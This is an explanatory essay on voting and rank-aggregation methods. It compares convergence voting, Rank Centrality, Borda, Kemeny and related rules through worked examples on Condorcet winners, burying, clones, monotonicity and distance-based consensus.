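Rank Centrality gives a pair compared by five people as much weight as one compared by five million. When applied to results from the 2002 NASCAR season, it ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second among 83 drivers, although each had raced only once. Negahban and colleagues suggest adding imaginary results to each pair. With one imaginary win for each side, one win in one race counts as about 67 percent instead of 100, while 100 wins in 100 races still count as 99 percent.

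Convergence voting uses the number of votes directly, so a pair that few people compare has little influence. Bana and colleagues illustrate the difference with 20 voters, of whom only five compare A with B:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A and B | 4 prefer B, 1 prefers A |
| A and C | 12 prefer C, 8 prefer A |
| B and C | 11 prefer C, 9 prefer B |

If a, b and c are the scores, the balance equations for convergence voting are:

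$$16a = b + 8c, \qquad 12b = 4a + 9c, \qquad 17c = 12a + 11b$$

Rank Centrality treats the 4 to 1 result as 80 percent to 20 percent, which has the same effect as a vote of 16 to 4 among all 20 people. Its equations are:

$$28a = 4b + 8c, \qquad 15b = 16a + 9c, \qquad 17c = 12a + 11b$$

The two methods choose different winners:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence voting | 22.4% | 37.5% | 40.1% |
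| Rank Centrality | 17.5% | 42.6% | 39.9% |

Bana and colleagues accept B as the winner if all 20 voters compare A with B and split 16 to 4. They object to B winning when only five voters make that comparison, especially as C is the Condorcet winner. Under convergence voting, B and C would tie if ten voters compared A with B and split 8 to 2, so at this 4-to-1 ratio B wins only if more than ten of the 20 voters compare A with B.

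Four wins out of five is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives at least four heads in five tosses 19 percent of the time. This supports giving the pair less weight. But convergence voting treats the 15 people who didn't compare A with B as indifferent between them. That is reasonable in an election where everyone could have compared them, but less so in a survey where researchers asked only five people about that pair, because the winner then depends on how the researchers distributed the questions.

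If the results fitted the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the number of comparisons between two options would not matter. It would multiply the flow in both directions by the same amount, so the pair would stay in balance and both methods would recover the true strengths. The methods can disagree only when the results depart from the model, either by chance or because no single set of strengths describes people's preferences.

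### Averaging opinions with neighbours

People can also reach a consensus by changing their opinions when they talk to each other. *A General Framework for Distributed Vote Aggregation* (Touri, Farnoud and colleagues, 2012) models a society in which everyone gives each candidate a numerical score. Two people at a time discuss some of the candidates, and for each candidate they discuss, both adopt the average of their two scores. If their scores for a candidate are 8 and 4, both change to 6.

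Their total is 12 before and after the conversation, so the average score across the society never changes. Touri and colleagues proved that everyone's scores settle with probability 1, whoever meets whom and whatever they discuss, but different people's scores may settle at different values. For example, if people discuss a candidate only when their scores are less than one point apart, the two people above never influence each other directly. People are certain to agree on a candidate if a chain of people who keep discussing that candidate connects the whole society. Everyone's score then approaches the original average. If the scores are Borda points, the final ranking is the Borda ranking.

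*Building Consensus via Iterative Voting* (Hassanzadeh, Yaakobi and colleagues, 2013) starts with complete rankings instead. One voter at a time changes their ballot to bring it closer to those of selected peers. In one version, the voter swaps two adjacent candidates at each step, and agreement depends on conditions that the paper identifies. In the other, the voter averages their ballot with those of peers, which can move several candidates at once. Hassanzadeh and colleagues proved that the ballots in this second version converge to a single ranking, and calculated how quickly.

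Averaging can also count votes without a central authority, and without anyone changing their mind. In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026), each device in a network holds one ranking and can communicate only with its neighbours. For the Borda rule, a device stores the position of each option. If two neighbours hold A, B, C and B, C, A, their averaged positions are 2 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.5 for C. For the Copeland rule, a device stores a 1 or a 0 for each pair to record which option ranks higher. As neighbours keep averaging, these numbers approach the shares in the pairwise matrix. Each device then works out a ranking from its own averages.

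Le Caillec and colleagues proved that these rankings converge to the one a central count would give, as long as small changes in the averages would not alter that ranking. The expected number of pairs in the wrong order falls exponentially, and faster in a well-connected network. The guarantee is weaker when the options are nearly tied. The devices don't need exact averages, because small errors don't change the ranking when the options are clearly separated.

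They tested the method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 504 ballots from the 2005 election for leader of Debian, a software project. The sushi test ran for 200,000 exchanges, an average of 80 per device. In both tests, Borda and Copeland gave the same consensus ranking, and the average error fell exponentially. It fell more slowly when the devices could communicate only with neighbours on a grid than when any two could communicate.

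In another test with 3,000 devices and seven options, between 1 and 45 percent of the devices were corrupted, meaning they started with the exact reverse of the true ranking. Early in the process, Copeland began to fail with fewer corrupted devices than Borda did, but it had smaller errors as the false rankings spread. Both rules tolerated much more corruption than the theory guarantees. The test assumed that corrupted devices average correctly after they start, so it doesn't cover devices that keep sending false numbers. The method also offers no privacy, because a device's first message reveals its ranking.

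### Filling in missing opinions by majority

In a committee, some members may have no opinion about some pairs of options. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Botan, Rey and Terzopoulou (2022) study what happens when a group discusses one pair at a time and undecided members adopt the majority opinion. Members keep the opinions they already have and must stay consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and then comes to prefer B to C must also prefer A to C. Once the group has discussed every pair, everyone has a complete ranking, but the group may have no Condorcet winner.

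The order of discussion can decide the result. Suppose five people begin with these preferences:

| Voters | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 2 | A over B |
| 2 | B over A |
| 1 | B over C over A |

B starts as the Condorcet winner, beating A by 3 to 2 and C by 1 to 0. The group discusses A and B first, and nobody changes their mind because everyone already has an opinion. It then discusses A and C. The only person with an opinion prefers C, so the other four adopt that view. The two who prefer A to B now prefer C to A, so they must also prefer C to B. When the group turns to B and C, C leads by 2 to 1, and the remaining two adopt C over B. C is now the Condorcet winner, by 4 to 1 over B and 5 to 0 over A. If the group had discussed B and C first, B would have remained the winner.

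Botan and colleagues proved that with three options there is always a Condorcet winner at the end, though it may differ from the original one, as in this example. With four or more options, there may be no Condorcet winner at the end. With five or more, an option that initially lost to every other can become the Condorcet winner. The original winner stays the Condorcet winner if each person sorts all the options into levels and lacks opinions only about options on the same level. The example does not meet this condition because the first two people rank A above B but have no opinion on how C compares with either.

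These failures were rare in simulations. For each odd number of voters up to 25, Botan and colleagues generated five million random sets of incomplete preferences over five options. A Condorcet winner almost always existed at the end, whether or not there had been one at the start. They also tried all 46,080 possible discussion orders for 20,000 groups of 11 people with four options. The chair could rarely make a Condorcet winner disappear or arrange for a particular option to win. But the preferences were random, so the results do not show how often such failures would occur in real committees.

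### Moving towards a compromise

Sometimes a group has to agree on several connected questions. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable, which is true only if the first two answers are yes:

| | Valid? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
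| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers can be inconsistent even when each judge's answers are consistent. *Iterative Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik and Jamroga, 2018) proposes that each judge repeatedly move to a neighbouring set of consistent answers if this reduces the total distance to the other judges' answers. Whether the judges reach a consensus depends on which sets count as neighbours.

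If neighbouring sets of answers differ in exactly one answer, the judges are stuck. Judge 1 can move only to three noes, which is one answer closer to Judge 2 but one further from Judge 3. Judge 2 has the same problem, and Judge 3 cannot change any single answer without becoming inconsistent. If two sets instead count as neighbours whenever no consistent compromise lies between them, Judges 1 and 2 are each one step from Judge 3 and two steps from each other. Both move to Judge 3's position, so all three find the defendant liable, although two of them began by finding the defendant not liable.

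Slavkovik and Jamroga also consider a version in which people can move to any consistent set in one step. If one set is more common than any other, everyone adopts it in the first round. If there is a tie, a group with an odd number of members still reaches agreement with probability 1, because random moves eventually break the tie.

For the two versions with smaller steps, they proved that odd groups of more than three people reach agreement with probability 1 under further conditions. People must be able to move between the initial positions through neighbouring consistent sets, and the network of positions between them must have a simple shape, such as a tree or a single ring. Three people spaced equally around a ring never move. An even group can also fail to agree, because two halves one step apart may keep swapping places. Changing one answer at a time guarantees that any answer everyone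 gives at the start remains in the final agreement, but the version based on compromises doesn't.

### Voting in groups of three

Comparing every option becomes impractical when thousands of people each submit a proposal. Goel and Lee (2012), in *Triadic Consensus*, give each participant a labeled ball in an urn, then repeatedly draw and replace three balls. Each of the three people votes between the other two people's proposals. If one person gets two votes, all three balls take that person's label. If two of the balls have the same label, all three take it without a vote. The process ends when only one label remains.

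Suppose that the participants lie along a line and prefer proposals closer to their own. The middle person in any group of three then wins, so the extremes tend to disappear. Goel and Lee proved that with $n$ participants, the probability that the person in position $i$ wins is

$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\binom{n-1}{i-1}.$$

With five people, the probabilities of winning, from one end of the line to the other, are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The process always produces a winner, but the median participant, who is the Condorcet winner, is the most likely to win but may lose.

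With 10,000 people, the standard deviation is about 50 positions. The winner is within 50 positions of the middle about 68 percent of the time, and within 100 positions about 95 percent of the time. Goel and Lee give 95 percent for the 50-position range, but by their formula that would require about four balls per person. They estimate an average of 177 comparisons per participant and conjecture that the true figure is about 13.

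Honest voters on a line never produce a three-way tie, so Goel and Lee remove the three balls after such a tie to discourage manipulation. They proved that there is an equilibrium that gives each participant the same chance of winning as honest voting does. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The result holds if each further step away from a person's own position hurts that person at least as much as the previous one.

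The proofs cover only positions on a line, but simulations in two dimensions also gave good results. On a grid of 6,400 people, the winners were close to the centre, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 grid steps, and each person cast an average of 7.3 votes. In a harder test, Goel and Lee placed 6,400 people around a circle and one at its centre. The person at the centre was the Condorcet winner and won 30 percent of the time.

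## When does convergence voting choose a different winner from other rules?

Convergence voting doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner. In the 21-voter profile it elects B, as Borda does, although C beats every rival. Bana and colleagues give a smaller profile, with 20 voters, that makes the reason easier to see:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 8 | C, B, A |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 4 | B, A, C |
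| 3 | A, C, B |
| 1 | A, B, C |

C beats B by 11 to 9 and A by 12 to 8, so C is the Condorcet winner. But B has a larger win over A, 16 to 4, and convergence voting chooses B with 42.6 percent, against 39.9 percent for C and 17.5 percent for A.

B overtakes C because of the support that passes through A. Eight voters prefer A to C, so support flows from C to A at a rate of 8, and 16/28 of what leaves A goes to B. Support flows from B to A at a rate of only 4, and 12/28 of what leaves A goes to C. Adding these indirect flows to the direct ones gives 9 + 8 × 16/28, or 13.6, from C to B, and 11 + 4 × 12/28, or 12.7, from B to C. The scores of B and C are therefore in the ratio 13.6 to 12.7.

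The difference between the detours is (8 × 16 − 4 × 12)/28. Since 8 is 20 − 12 and 4 is 20 − 16, this simplifies to 20 × (16 − 12)/28, or about 2.9, which is more than C's majority of 2. The same simplification works for any three options that every voter ranks. Let $M$ be C's majority over B, $D$ the number of extra votes that B gets against A compared with C, $L$ the total number of votes A loses, and $n$ the number of voters. Then B finishes above C when

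$$D \cdot \frac{n}{L} > M.$$

Borda puts B above C when $D > M$. When there is a Condorcet winner, a rule that always elects it ignores $D$. Convergence voting counts $D$ but adjusts it for the strength of A. If C is the Condorcet winner and B does better than C against A, then B and C each get more than half the votes against A, so $L$ is larger than $n$ and $D$ counts for less than under Borda. With three options and complete ballots, convergence voting therefore puts B above a Condorcet winner C only when Borda does too.

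Borda and convergence voting choose different winners more often. Herrero and Villar (2019), in *The Borda-Condorcet Social Evaluation Function*, separately proposed a rule that gives the same scores as convergence voting when nobody submits ties. In one of their examples, 70 of 100 voters rank four options A, B, C, D, 25 rank them B, C, D, A, and 5 rank them C, B, A, D. Borda elects B by 225 points to 215, even though 70 voters put A first. Convergence voting elects A, with a score of 45 percent to B's 39 percent.

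Convergence voting and the Borda count gave almost the same order when Herrero and Villar applied them to the 2017 Solar Decathlon, in which 11 university teams designed efficient houses and were ranked separately on each of ten criteria. Both rules chose the official winner, and convergence voting changed the Borda order only by moving one team from joint fifth to fourth. That team beat the winner on three criteria, while its two closest competitors each did so on two. Both rules differed more from the official ranking than from each other. The team officially placed second came fourth under Borda and fifth under convergence voting.

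### Strength of preference or a spoiler?

Bana and colleagues think B is a reasonable winner of the 20-voter election. Without A, they argue, the ballots show only that 11 people prefer C and nine prefer B, and B's supporters might feel more strongly. Where voters rank A gives some evidence that they do, because four of the nine put A between B and C, while none of the 11 do. Those four voters are the only reason B does better against A than C does, since the other 16 put B and C on the same side of A.

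A defender of Condorcet can reply that the gap between two candidates on a ballot is a poor measure of how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. Someone who ranks B, A, C may find all three nearly equal, while someone who ranks C, B, A may think C excellent and the other two terrible. Regardless of the gaps, 11 of the 20 voters would vote to replace B with C.

The result also depends on A, who finishes last. If A withdraws, C beats B by 55 percent to 45. A is therefore a spoiler, which Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, describes as a candidate whose presence makes a would-be winner lose. When there is a Condorcet winner, rules that always elect that candidate avoid this problem, because removing a loser doesn't affect the winner's victories over the remaining candidates.

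Bana and colleagues use A's withdrawal to show that their rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Changing the ballots without removing a candidate also shows this. If the four voters who rank B, A, C switch to B, C, A, the scores become 48.1 percent for C, 40.7 percent for B and 11.1 percent for A, even though no voter has changed their order of B and C. Bana and colleagues consider independence a debatable requirement, since it would rule out any use of A as evidence for comparing B and C.

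The gap is some evidence, because a voter who sees a large difference between B and C has more room to fit A between them. But it is weak evidence when it comes from only four voters' opinions of one other candidate, which they can easily fake.

### Burying a rival

Burying means ranking a strong rival below options that one likes less, to help a favourite win. Bana and colleagues illustrate it with 25 voters. Suppose 15 people rank the candidates C, B, A, and the other ten sincerely rank them B, C, A. Everyone agrees that A is worst, and C should win. Some of B's supporters then submit B, A, C instead:

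| Voters who bury C | Borda: B | Borda: C | Convergence: A | Convergence: B | Convergence: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 40 | 0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 6 | 35 | 34 | 6.7% | 44.0% | 49.3% |
| 9 | 35 | 31 | 9.7% | 45.8% | 44.4% |

Under Borda, B wins if six of its ten supporters bury C, while five produce only a tie. Under convergence voting, nine must bury C. In the formula above, $D$ is the number of voters who bury C, and after the adjustment for A's weakness it must exceed C's majority of 5. The adjusted figure is 8 × 25/42, or 4.8, with eight voters and 9 × 25/41, or 5.5, with nine. Burying can't succeed here under a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, because C still beats A by 15 to 10 even if all ten take part.

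More unpopular candidates make burying easier, because each voter can then put C below several of them. Bana and colleagues report that with three such candidates, two voters are enough under Borda and four under convergence voting. They also mention the Dowdall system, a relative of Borda that gives a first choice one point, a second choice half a point, a third choice a third of a point, and so on. They consider their own rule a more natural way to limit the influence of unpopular candidates, but don't compare the two numerically. The same 25 voters give these results:

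| Unpopular candidates | Needed under Borda | Needed under convergence voting | Needed under Dowdall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | impossible |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | impossible |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Convergence voting resists burying better than Borda in most of these cases, but the Dowdall system does much better than either because it gives first choices more weight, which brings it closer to plurality.

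Convergence voting also loses its advantage over Borda in the 20-voter election if the four voters who rank B, A, C really prefer C to A. If they vote sincerely, C wins under both rules, and it takes three of them burying C to elect B under either rule. Here A is less unpopular and already has four first-place votes, so convergence voting reduces A's influence less.

If one of the voters in this election who rank B, A, C switches to A, B, C, Borda and convergence voting both elect B. The balance equations for convergence voting give B 40.6 percent and C 40.0 percent. Bana and colleagues mistakenly report that convergence voting elects C, and they present this variation as an example of disagreement with Borda.

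### Adding a duplicate

A duplicate is an option that voters treat as nearly identical to another. Social choice theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed that adding or removing a clone should not affect the result, except that if the winner is removed, its remaining clone should win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that this requirement, called independence of clones, is a special case of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

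Bana and colleagues don't test duplicates, but the 25-voter profile shows that their rule fails the requirement. In the version where six people bury C, C still beats B by 49 percent to 44. Adding a second copy of A, which every voter ranks next to the first, makes B win, even though the new candidate is as unpopular as A and changes nobody's opinion of B or C. The scores become 46.8 percent for B, 41.8 percent for C and 11.4 percent for the two copies together, however voters rank one copy against the other. One copy gives B an advantage of 6 × 25/44, or 3.4, which is less than C's majority of 5, but two copies raise that advantage to 6.8.

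A candidate can also benefit from its own duplicate. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer B to A, so B wins by 60 percent to 40. A's supporters then nominate A2, whom everyone considers slightly worse than A. The 60 voters now rank the candidates B, A, A2, and the other 40 rank them A, A2, B. If $a$, $a_2$ and $b$ are the scores, the balance equations for the two As are:

$$60a = 40b + 100a_2, \qquad 160a_2 = 40b$$

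A now wins with 46.4 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for B and 10.7 percent for A2. B loses although 60 percent of voters rank it first. All 100 voters prefer A to A2, so the support A2 takes from B tends to move on to A. To win despite this tactic, B would need about 62 percent of voters to rank it first under convergence voting, or two thirds under Borda. If A had three duplicates that every voter ranked in the same order, even 70 percent would not be enough under convergence voting.

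The effect is more troubling when the scores determine seats in a parliament. A party with 40 percent of the vote could split into two nearly identical parties and win 57 percent of the seats, because each one draws its own share of support away from the opponent. Under plurality, duplicates usually hurt each other by dividing the same first-place votes.

Delemazure lists three well-known rules that are independent of clones. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Ranked Pairs accepts majority results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle. The Schulze rule compares candidates by the strongest chains of majority victories between them. With four or more candidates, these rules can fail when an arbitrarily small share of voters rank other candidates between the two near-clones.

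Near-clones matter more in practice, since exact clones are rare in large elections. Delemazure examined the complete rankings submitted in 1,070 local Scottish elections and found no exact clones. However, at least 80 percent of these voters ranked the two candidates next to each other in 664 pairs, and in 99.4 percent of those pairs both candidates belonged to the same party. Exact clones did appear in 22 of 48 figure-skating contests, which have far fewer voters. In these votes and a set of small-group deliberations, the closer the two most similar options were to being exact clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the winner. This was especially true under the three rules above. The problem also arises in AI training, where a language model can produce many versions of the same answer.

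### Combining two groups

Convergence voting can also elect C in each of two groups but B when they vote together. Herrero and Villar give an example, here with the options renamed to match those above:

| Group | Voters and rankings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 rank C, B, A; 99 rank A, B, C | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.6% |
| Second | 17 rank C, B, A; 10 rank B, A, C | 10.4% | 43.6% | 45.9% |
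| Both | all 226 voters | 29.9% | 35.2% | 34.9% |

C beats B by 1 vote in the first group and 7 in the second, so C leads by 8 in the combined group. Against A, B does no better than C in the first group but gets ten more votes than C in the second, so $D$ is 10. A is weak in the second group, so these ten votes count as only 10 × 27/44, or 6.1, which is less than C's majority of 7. A is much stronger in the combined group, so they count as 10 × 226/244, or 9.3, which is enough to overcome C's majority of 8.

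Convergence voting ranks the options C, B, A for each group separately, but B, C, A when the groups' votes are combined. It therefore fails Conitzer and Sandholm's test for rules that estimate a true ranking or winner, even though it recovers the true strengths from enough data when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

### Can moving up a ballot hurt an option?

Bana and colleagues say that convergence voting "is not monotonic", while Herrero and Villar list monotonicity among the properties of their version, but they are referring to different conditions. A rule is monotonic in the ordinary sense if a winner still wins after some voters move it higher on their ballots and change nothing else. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) distinguishes this from a stronger condition, Maskin monotonicity, which requires a winner to still win as long as every voter still prefers it to all the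 options they preferred it to before. Voters may reorder the other options in any way.

Bana and colleagues test the stronger condition with the same change that showed that independence fails. In the 20-voter election, the four voters who rank B, A, C switch to B, C, A. All four still put B first, but C becomes the winner. Borda also fails this test, because C's score rises from 23 to 27 while B's stays at 25. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that when there are three or more options, any rule that always picks a single winner, respects a unanimous first choice and is Maskin monotonic must be a dictatorship. Failing the condition is therefore not a problem specific to convergence voting.

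The same example is consistent with ordinary monotonicity. C is the option that moved up, and its score rose from 39.9 to 48.1 percent.

This holds in general. Suppose one voter moves X above Y and changes nothing else. In the series of challenges that gives the scores, Y then replaces X as the tentative winner less often, and X replaces Y more often. The process therefore sometimes stays at X when it would have left, and sometimes returns to X when it would have stayed at Y. Neither change can increase the average number of rounds that the process spends at any other option between one visit to X and the next, so every rival's score falls or stays the same relative to X's.

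If X moves up several places, the argument applies to each place in turn. Under convergence voting, moving an option up a ballot can therefore never lower its score or stop it from winning, even when some options absorb all the support.

Under instant-runoff voting, a candidate can lose because some voters ranked it higher. Suppose 39 voters rank three candidates A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and 26 rank them C, A, B. C has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated, and A beats B by 65 to 35. If ten of the voters who rank B first move A to the top of their ballots, B is eliminated instead, and A loses to C by 51 to 49. Convergence voting avoids this problem because it is monotonic, but clones can change its winner, whereas instant-runoff voting is independent of exact clones.

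## How do distance-based methods and averaging find a consensus?

Distance-based aggregation chooses the outcome with the smallest total or average distance to the individual inputs. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed this for rankings in 1959 as a way around Arrow's theorem. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Democracy*, reports that Kemeny knew his rule violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives and was not troubled by it. Kemeny thought that if the ranking most similar to the ballots breaks that condition, the condition is unreasonable. But which ranking is most similar depends on how we measure similarity.

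### Two distances and the same cycle

The Kemeny distance compares two rankings one pair of options at a time. A pair adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put it in opposite orders, 1 if one ranking has a tie where the other has a preference, and 0 if they agree. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. When the ballots have no ties, many writers add 1 instead of 2 for each reversed pair, which halves the distance between any two rankings without ties.

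In the earlier Condorcet cycle, the three voters rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Any two of these ballots disagree on two pairs, so they are 4 apart. A ranking that ties all three options is 1 away from each ballot on each of the three pairs, so its distance to every ballot is 3. The Kemeny rule returns the three voters' own rankings as joint winners because each has a total distance of 8 from the ballots, while the tie, which looks like the natural compromise, has a total of 9.

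In 1978 Wade Cook and Lawrence Seiford proposed a distance based on positions. The top option has position 1, the next has position 2, and so on, while tied options share the average of the places they occupy. The Cook–Seiford distance is the sum of the differences between each option's positions in the two rankings. From A > B > C to B > C > A, option A moves two places and the others move one each, so the distance is still 4. In the three-way tie, however, every option has position 2, so the tie is only 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 away from A > B > C.

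| Average distance to the three ballots | Any voter's own ranking | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 8/3 | 3 |
| Cook–Seiford | 8/3 | 2 |

Rabinowicz traces the difference to which rankings count as lying between two others under each distance. Under Kemeny's distance, an intermediate ranking must keep everything the two rankings agree on. A > B > C and B > C > A both put B above C, but the tie does not, so the distance between them through the tie is 3 + 3 = 6, compared with 4 directly. Under Cook and Seiford's distance, an intermediate ranking only has to give each option a position between its positions in the other two. The tie does this, so the distance through it is 2 + 2 = 4, the same as the direct distance.

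Each distance is the only one that satisfies its inventors' axioms, and the two sets of axioms differ mainly in this definition. The cycle doesn't show which distance is better. The Cook–Seiford distance ties all the options, while the Kemeny distance leaves the group to choose among three rankings, each of which overrules a two-to-one majority.

Both distances also give a change at the top of a ranking the same weight as the same change at the bottom. In *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012) argue that this is wrong for search results, where the first link gets far more clicks than the second, while links lower down get similar numbers of clicks. They developed distances that give more weight to swaps near the top.

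### Why mean ranks give the Borda order

The mean and the median of a set of numbers are both nearest points, but for different distances. To find the number $t$ with the smallest total squared difference from $x_1, \dots, x_n$, we set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = -2\sum_i (x_i - t) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i.$$

The mean of a list of numbers is the value $t$ that minimizes the sum of squared differences from them. If we minimize the sum of absolute differences instead, the answer is the median. Moving $t$ slightly to the right adds the same small amount to its distance from every number on its left and subtracts that amount from its distance to every number on its right, so the total is smallest when equally many numbers lie on each side. For 1, 2 and 9, the mean is 4 and the median is 2.

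We can apply this to the positions that voters give an option. A voter who ranks $m$ options and places $x$ above $k$ of them gives $x$ position $m - k$, and $k$ is also the number of pairwise votes that $x$ receives from that voter. Across $n$ complete ballots,

$$\text{mean rank of } x = m - \frac{\text{Borda score of } x}{n}.$$

Ordering options by mean rank therefore always gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which adds up each option's pairwise votes. Among rankings without ties, this one also has the smallest total squared difference from the positions on the ballots, because swapping two options to put the one with the better mean rank first always reduces that total.

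The 21-voter profile from the first section gives these positions:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 2.86 | 1.90 | 2.19 | 3.05 |
| Median rank | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Three reasonable distances lead to three different rankings of the four options. The means give the Borda ranking, B, C, A, D. The medians put A last, as 13 of the 21 voters do. Minimising the Cook–Seiford distance, which uses absolute differences, gives B, C, D, A as the best ranking without ties. The Kemeny rule gives C, B, D, A.

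The equivalence with Borda requires complete ballots. If one voter ranks only two options and another ranks ten, second place counts as 2 in both cases, even though the first voter's second choice beat no other options and the other's beat eight.

### Averaging whole rankings

Kemeny also suggested a second rule, which minimises the sum of the squared Kemeny distances. By analogy with numbers, this is the mean ranking and his better-known rule gives the median ranking. The mean ranking is not the same as ordering options by mean rank. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives an example with 41 voters: 21 rank the options A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, four rank them C, A, B, and 11 rank them C, B, A. Counting each reversed pair once, the two leading candidates for the consensus compare as follows:

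| Consensus | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 51 | 135 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 106 |

The median ranking is A, B, C, which is also the Borda order. The mean ranking is B, A, C, even though a majority of voters submitted A, B, C. Young attributes this to the 11 voters who submitted C, B, A. Each of their rankings is three swaps away from the majority's, and the mean squares that distance to 9, so these voters pull B above A mainly because of their unusual opinion of C.

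Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, defend the mean for cases where a majority shouldn't decide everything. Suppose someone booking a hotel wants a list based 60 percent on price, 30 percent on reviews and 10 percent on location. The Kemeny rule returns the price ranking, and the reviews and location rankings have no effect.

A consensus between two rankings that disagree on $d$ pairs is $x$ swaps from the first and $d - x$ from the second. If the first has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the mean rule minimises $wx^2 + (1-w)(d-x)^2$, which is smallest at $x = (1-w)d$, rounded to a whole number. Lederer and colleagues took six hotels in New Haven whose price and review rankings disagreed on ten pairs. With 70 percent of the weight on price, the mean ranking agreed with price on seven of those pairs and with reviews on the other three. The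 median rule minimises $wx + (1-w)(d-x)$, so it returns the first ranking unchanged ($x = 0$) whenever $w$ is more than one half.

For more than two rankings, Lederer and colleagues proved a looser guarantee, that a ranking with 80 percent of the weight disagrees with the mean ranking on at most half of all pairs. The mean ranking also can't be computed from the pairwise matrix alone. As the first section showed, the ballots A, B, C and C, B, A have the same pairwise matrix as B, A, C and C, A, B, but B, A, C is a mean ranking only for the first two ballots.

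### The Kemeny rule needs only the pairwise matrix

The median rule, by contrast, can ignore who submitted which ballot. Whatever the consensus, each pair of options costs at least the number of voters on its smaller side. If the consensus overrules the majority on that pair, it also costs the margin, which is the difference between the two sides. The total distance is therefore

$$\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \text{smaller side} \;+ \sum_{\text{overruled majorities}} \text{margin}.$$

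Only the second sum depends on the consensus. In the 21-voter profile, the first sum is 41. The ranking C, B, D, A overrules no majority, so its total is also 41. The Borda ranking overrules the majority for C over B, which has a margin of 1, and the majority for D over A, which has a margin of 5, so its total is 6 higher.

When the majorities form a cycle, the rule has to overrule at least one of them. Young uses an example from Condorcet with 60 voters, of whom 33 prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C, and 35 prefer C to A. The margins are 6, 24 and 10. The rule overrules A's win over B because it has the smallest margin, and the resulting ranking is B, C, A.

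### Can every voting rule minimise a distance?

Borda and Kemeny both use the pairwise matrix and both minimise a distance, which makes it hard to separate pairwise methods from distance-based ones. A more general result in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, by Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, makes it harder still. It concerns rules that first decide which elections have an undisputed winner. For any other election, these rules find the nearest undisputed one and elect its winner.

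Three old rules fit this description with the same distance, the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to change the ballots:

- For Kemeny, an election is undisputed if all voters submit the same ranking.
- For Borda, it is undisputed if all voters put the same candidate first.
- For Dodgson's rule, it is undisputed if there is a Condorcet winner.

In the 21-voter profile, putting B first on every ballot takes 19 swaps and putting C first takes 25, so Borda elects B. C is already the Condorcet winner, so Dodgson's rule elects C with no swaps.

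If we may choose any distance, almost every voting rule can be described as electing the winner of the nearest undisputed election. The rule only has to elect the undisputed winner when there is one. Elkind and colleagues set the distance between an election and an undisputed one to 1 if the rule elects the undisputed winner, and to 2 otherwise. These distances meet the requirement that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, because 1 + 1 is not less than 2. *Distance rationalization of social rules* (2016) concludes that the interesting cases are those with a natural distance that is practical to compute.

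Convergence voting always elects a candidate whom every voter puts first, so it too minimises some distance. Calling a rule distance-based is therefore uninformative unless we restrict the distance. Elkind and colleagues suggest measuring how far each ballot has to change and then combining these amounts, for example by adding them. They proved that, when the undisputed case is a unanimous first choice, rules that combine the amounts by addition or a related standard formula always satisfy reinforcement. This is Conitzer and Sandholm's test, in which two groups that elect the same candidate must still elect that candidate when combined. Borda can be defined by such a formula, but convergence voting cannot because it fails the test, as the previous section showed. This distinction is more useful than the one between pairwise and distance-based methods.

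### The most likely true ranking

The Kemeny ranking is also the most likely true order if voters judge every pair correctly with the same probability $p$, above one half. Young illustrates this with the 60-voter example, supposing that A, B and C are policies for reducing crime and that voters disagree only about which works best. If a ranking is true and agrees with $s$ of the 180 pairwise votes, the probability of all 180 votes is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^{180-s}$. The ranking B, C, A agrees with 104 votes, and the next best, A, B, C, agrees with 100. With $p = 0.6$, the votes are about five times as probable under the first ranking as under the second.

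Voters who judged every pair independently could contradict themselves. The Mallows model, used in *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009), avoids this by assigning probabilities to whole rankings. A ranking's probability is proportional to $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the number of pairs it reverses from the true ranking and $\beta$ measures the voters' accuracy. Multiplying these probabilities adds up the distances, so the Kemeny ranking, which has the smallest total distance, is again the most likely one, whatever the value of $\beta$.

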